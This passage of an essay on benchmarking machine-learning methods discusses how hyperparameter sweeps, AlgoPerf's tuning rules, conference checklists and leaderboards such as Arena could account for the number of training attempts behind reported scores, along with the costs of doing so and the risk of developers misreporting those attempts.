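Stopping weak runs early could free most of the compute needed for these repeats. The organisers could take all 27 configurations through 30% of training, then finish the best nine and a random three of the other 18. Each of those three would count six times in the estimate of the family's average. This would use as much compute as 16.5 full runs instead of 27, or 396 instead of 648 for the whole sweep. Adding the repeats brings the total to 684. The averages would be less exact, and the evidence that early scores predict final ones comes only from DPO. The organisers should compare partial runs only within a family, since some methods may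 improve later in training than others.

A crashed run should stay in the results as a failure. Other failures are easy to miss because they produce no error message. In Hu and colleagues' audit of root-cause methods, a change in a software library made one method return its input columns in their original order in all 30 test cases. A sweep could catch similar failures by checking that every trained model differs from the one it started with.

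### Who chooses the search ranges

Organisers who choose the search ranges may choose badly for methods they don't know, as probably happened to SimPO in Li's comparison. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the optimisers that train neural networks, lets each method's supporters choose the range instead. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its first competition. Under the main rules, each entrant supplied one search range for all tasks. The organisers tuned each method five times with different seeds, each time drawing five configurations from the range and keeping the best time. They then used the median of the five best times.

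The repeats mattered on one image-recognition task, where several entries reached the target at least once but only one did so reliably. The winner of the competition's track without outside tuning would have ranked eighth under the main rules, so a sweep should report results at several budgets.

Supporters may know a good range only because people have spent years tuning the method. DPO's supporters would know to include low learning rates, while supporters of a neglected method might have to guess what to include. Equal numbers of runs would not remove that advantage. Extending the range whenever the best configuration lies at its edge, and giving every family the same number of extra runs, would partly address the problem. Revealing one of the three settings only after everyone has fixed their ranges would also help, by making it harder to tune for the test in advance. AlgoPerf's first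 competition similarly used altered versions of its tasks to discourage entrants from fitting their methods to the originals.

Organisers also need to check that each entry's label matches the method it uses. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports AlgoPerf's latest results, in which an entry labelled AdEMAMix, a newer optimiser, came second. Its settings made it practically identical to AdamW, the usual choice, so the result was evidence for careful tuning, not for AdEMAMix.

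### What a submission form would ask

A sweep covers only the methods and models that its organisers can afford, so better records on the leaderboard itself would still help. A useful form could be short:

| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did you make, including crashed runs and private tests? | Placing the score on a budget curve |
| What did the first attempt score, and why did you stop when you did? | Checking whether effort followed success |
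| Which ranges did you search, and how did you pick the winner? | Spotting narrow searches and poor selection |
| How much compute did all the attempts use? | Comparing families at equal compute |
| How many attempts failed, and how? | Correcting success rates for hidden failures |
| Which base model, data and earlier submissions did you build on? | Separating the method from its surroundings |

Some conferences already ask for part of this. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. The checklist guidelines tell researchers to disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, including preliminary or failed ones. Even so, researchers may disclose little. In its completed checklist, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answers "Yes" to the question about compute and describes the hardware,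 run times and fixed budget, but mentions no preliminary or failed runs.

EMNLP, a language-processing conference, uses a checklist to ask about the compute budget, the hyperparameter search, and whether a result is a single run, an average or a maximum. It published the answers for its 2025 papers, which makes them easier to check.

Leaderboards have looser requirements. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for methods that work on tables of data, aims to publish every submission attempt and lists unverified results separately, but this does not reveal how many models someone trained before submitting. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed exam, would show budgets next to scores and publish failure counts and the reasons for any exclusions. Once Arena begins testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score, but developers can still withdraw unreleased models. None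 of these leaderboards requires a count of training attempts.

### Cost, honesty and secrecy

At the run times in Li's study, the 648 runs would take about 800 GPU-hours of training if all three settings used models of around 1.5 billion parameters. That would cost about $2,000 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. The DPO runs by Mahadik and colleagues, which included models of up to 14 billion parameters and extensive testing, averaged roughly 83 GPU-hours each. A sweep at that rate would take about 54,000 GPU-hours and cost about $135,000, or more once reinforcement learning is included. Cost is therefore a serious objection only to a large sweep. Organisations sometimes pay for even larger comparisons, since AlgoPerf's first competition used about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

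Misreporting is harder to deal with. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the EMNLP checklists and found that about 45% of the explanations for a "no" answer in the main track were empty or no longer than ten words. Answers about experiments were better than most. A leaderboard that adjusted for the number of attempts would also give developers a reason to report fewer.

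If everyone reported half their attempts, $\log n$ would fall by the same amount for every submission, and the comparison between families would hardly change. But if only one family's teams reported 5 attempts when they had made 50, and the standard deviation were 4, the regression would attribute to that family about 4.4 points that came from extra tuning. Leaderboards would be safer if they counted attempts themselves where they can. Arena already runs its private tests, and an undated post, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, mentions more than 300 of them alongside more than 400 public models. Arena could publish the number for each developer without relying on developers to report honestly, though the count would miss models tested only in-house.

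Companies may also reasonably object that detailed answers about their search ranges and failures would reveal trade secrets, but a count of attempts reveals very little about a recipe. Even broad bands would help. If developers reported 1, 2–5, 6–20, 21–100 or more than 100 attempts, the expected best score would vary by only about 0.6 standard deviations within each of the three middle bands.

A leaderboard could add a column showing the number of attempts behind each entry, for readers who want to compare methods, without changing the ranking or limiting how many versions developers test. The operators of Arena might answer that recording effort is not a leaderboard's job. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if private testing helps developers match people's preferences. A long form for reporting effort could also discourage small teams from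 submitting good models.
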